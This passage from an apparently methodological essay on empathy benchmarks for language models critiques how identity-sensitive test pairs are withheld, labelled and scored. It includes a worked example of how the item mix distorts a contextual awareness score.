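Demir and colleagues plan to release the pairs but not the evaluation rubrics or the dataset splits. They say this is to avoid making "ground truth claims" about which queries should be invariant. The caution is understandable, since the classes involve contestable values. But the reported results depend on the rubrics and splits whether or not they are released, and withholding them makes it harder for others to find mistakes.

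For an empathy benchmark, it would be better to publish every pair with the share of people who placed it in each class, both overall and among members of the groups concerned. Other researchers could then set their own cut-off and see whether the results change.

### What carries over to empathy

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Demir and colleagues tested empathy itself. Their idea that transfers best to empathy benchmarks is to include situations in which identity should matter, because a benchmark without them rewards a model for ignoring identity. It is also useful to separate facts from values, for example by treating whether Muslims in Sara's position usually feel hurt as a factual question and whether a reply should mention her religion as partly a question of values.

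The answer keys are harder to transfer. A lawyer can look up whether an employer must allow a hijab, but there is no authority to consult on how hurt Sara is. For stories like hers, the builder needs reports from people who have been through something similar, and needs to know how much those reports differ. Invariance can therefore replace an answer key only for pairs where identity is irrelevant.

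The contextual awareness score also depends on the benchmark's mix of items. Suppose a benchmark has 40 pairs where identity matters and 40 where it doesn't. A model correctly distinguishes 28 of the first kind and wrongly distinguishes 12 of the second, so 28 of its 40 distinctions are correct and it scores 0.70. If the number of irrelevant pairs is increased to 400 and the model still wrongly distinguishes 30% of them, its score falls to 28 / 148 = 0.19, although the model hasn't changed. Reporting the 70% rate of correct distinctions and the 30% rate of false ones separately avoids this problem and lets users weigh the errors by how often each kind of situation arises in their own conversations.
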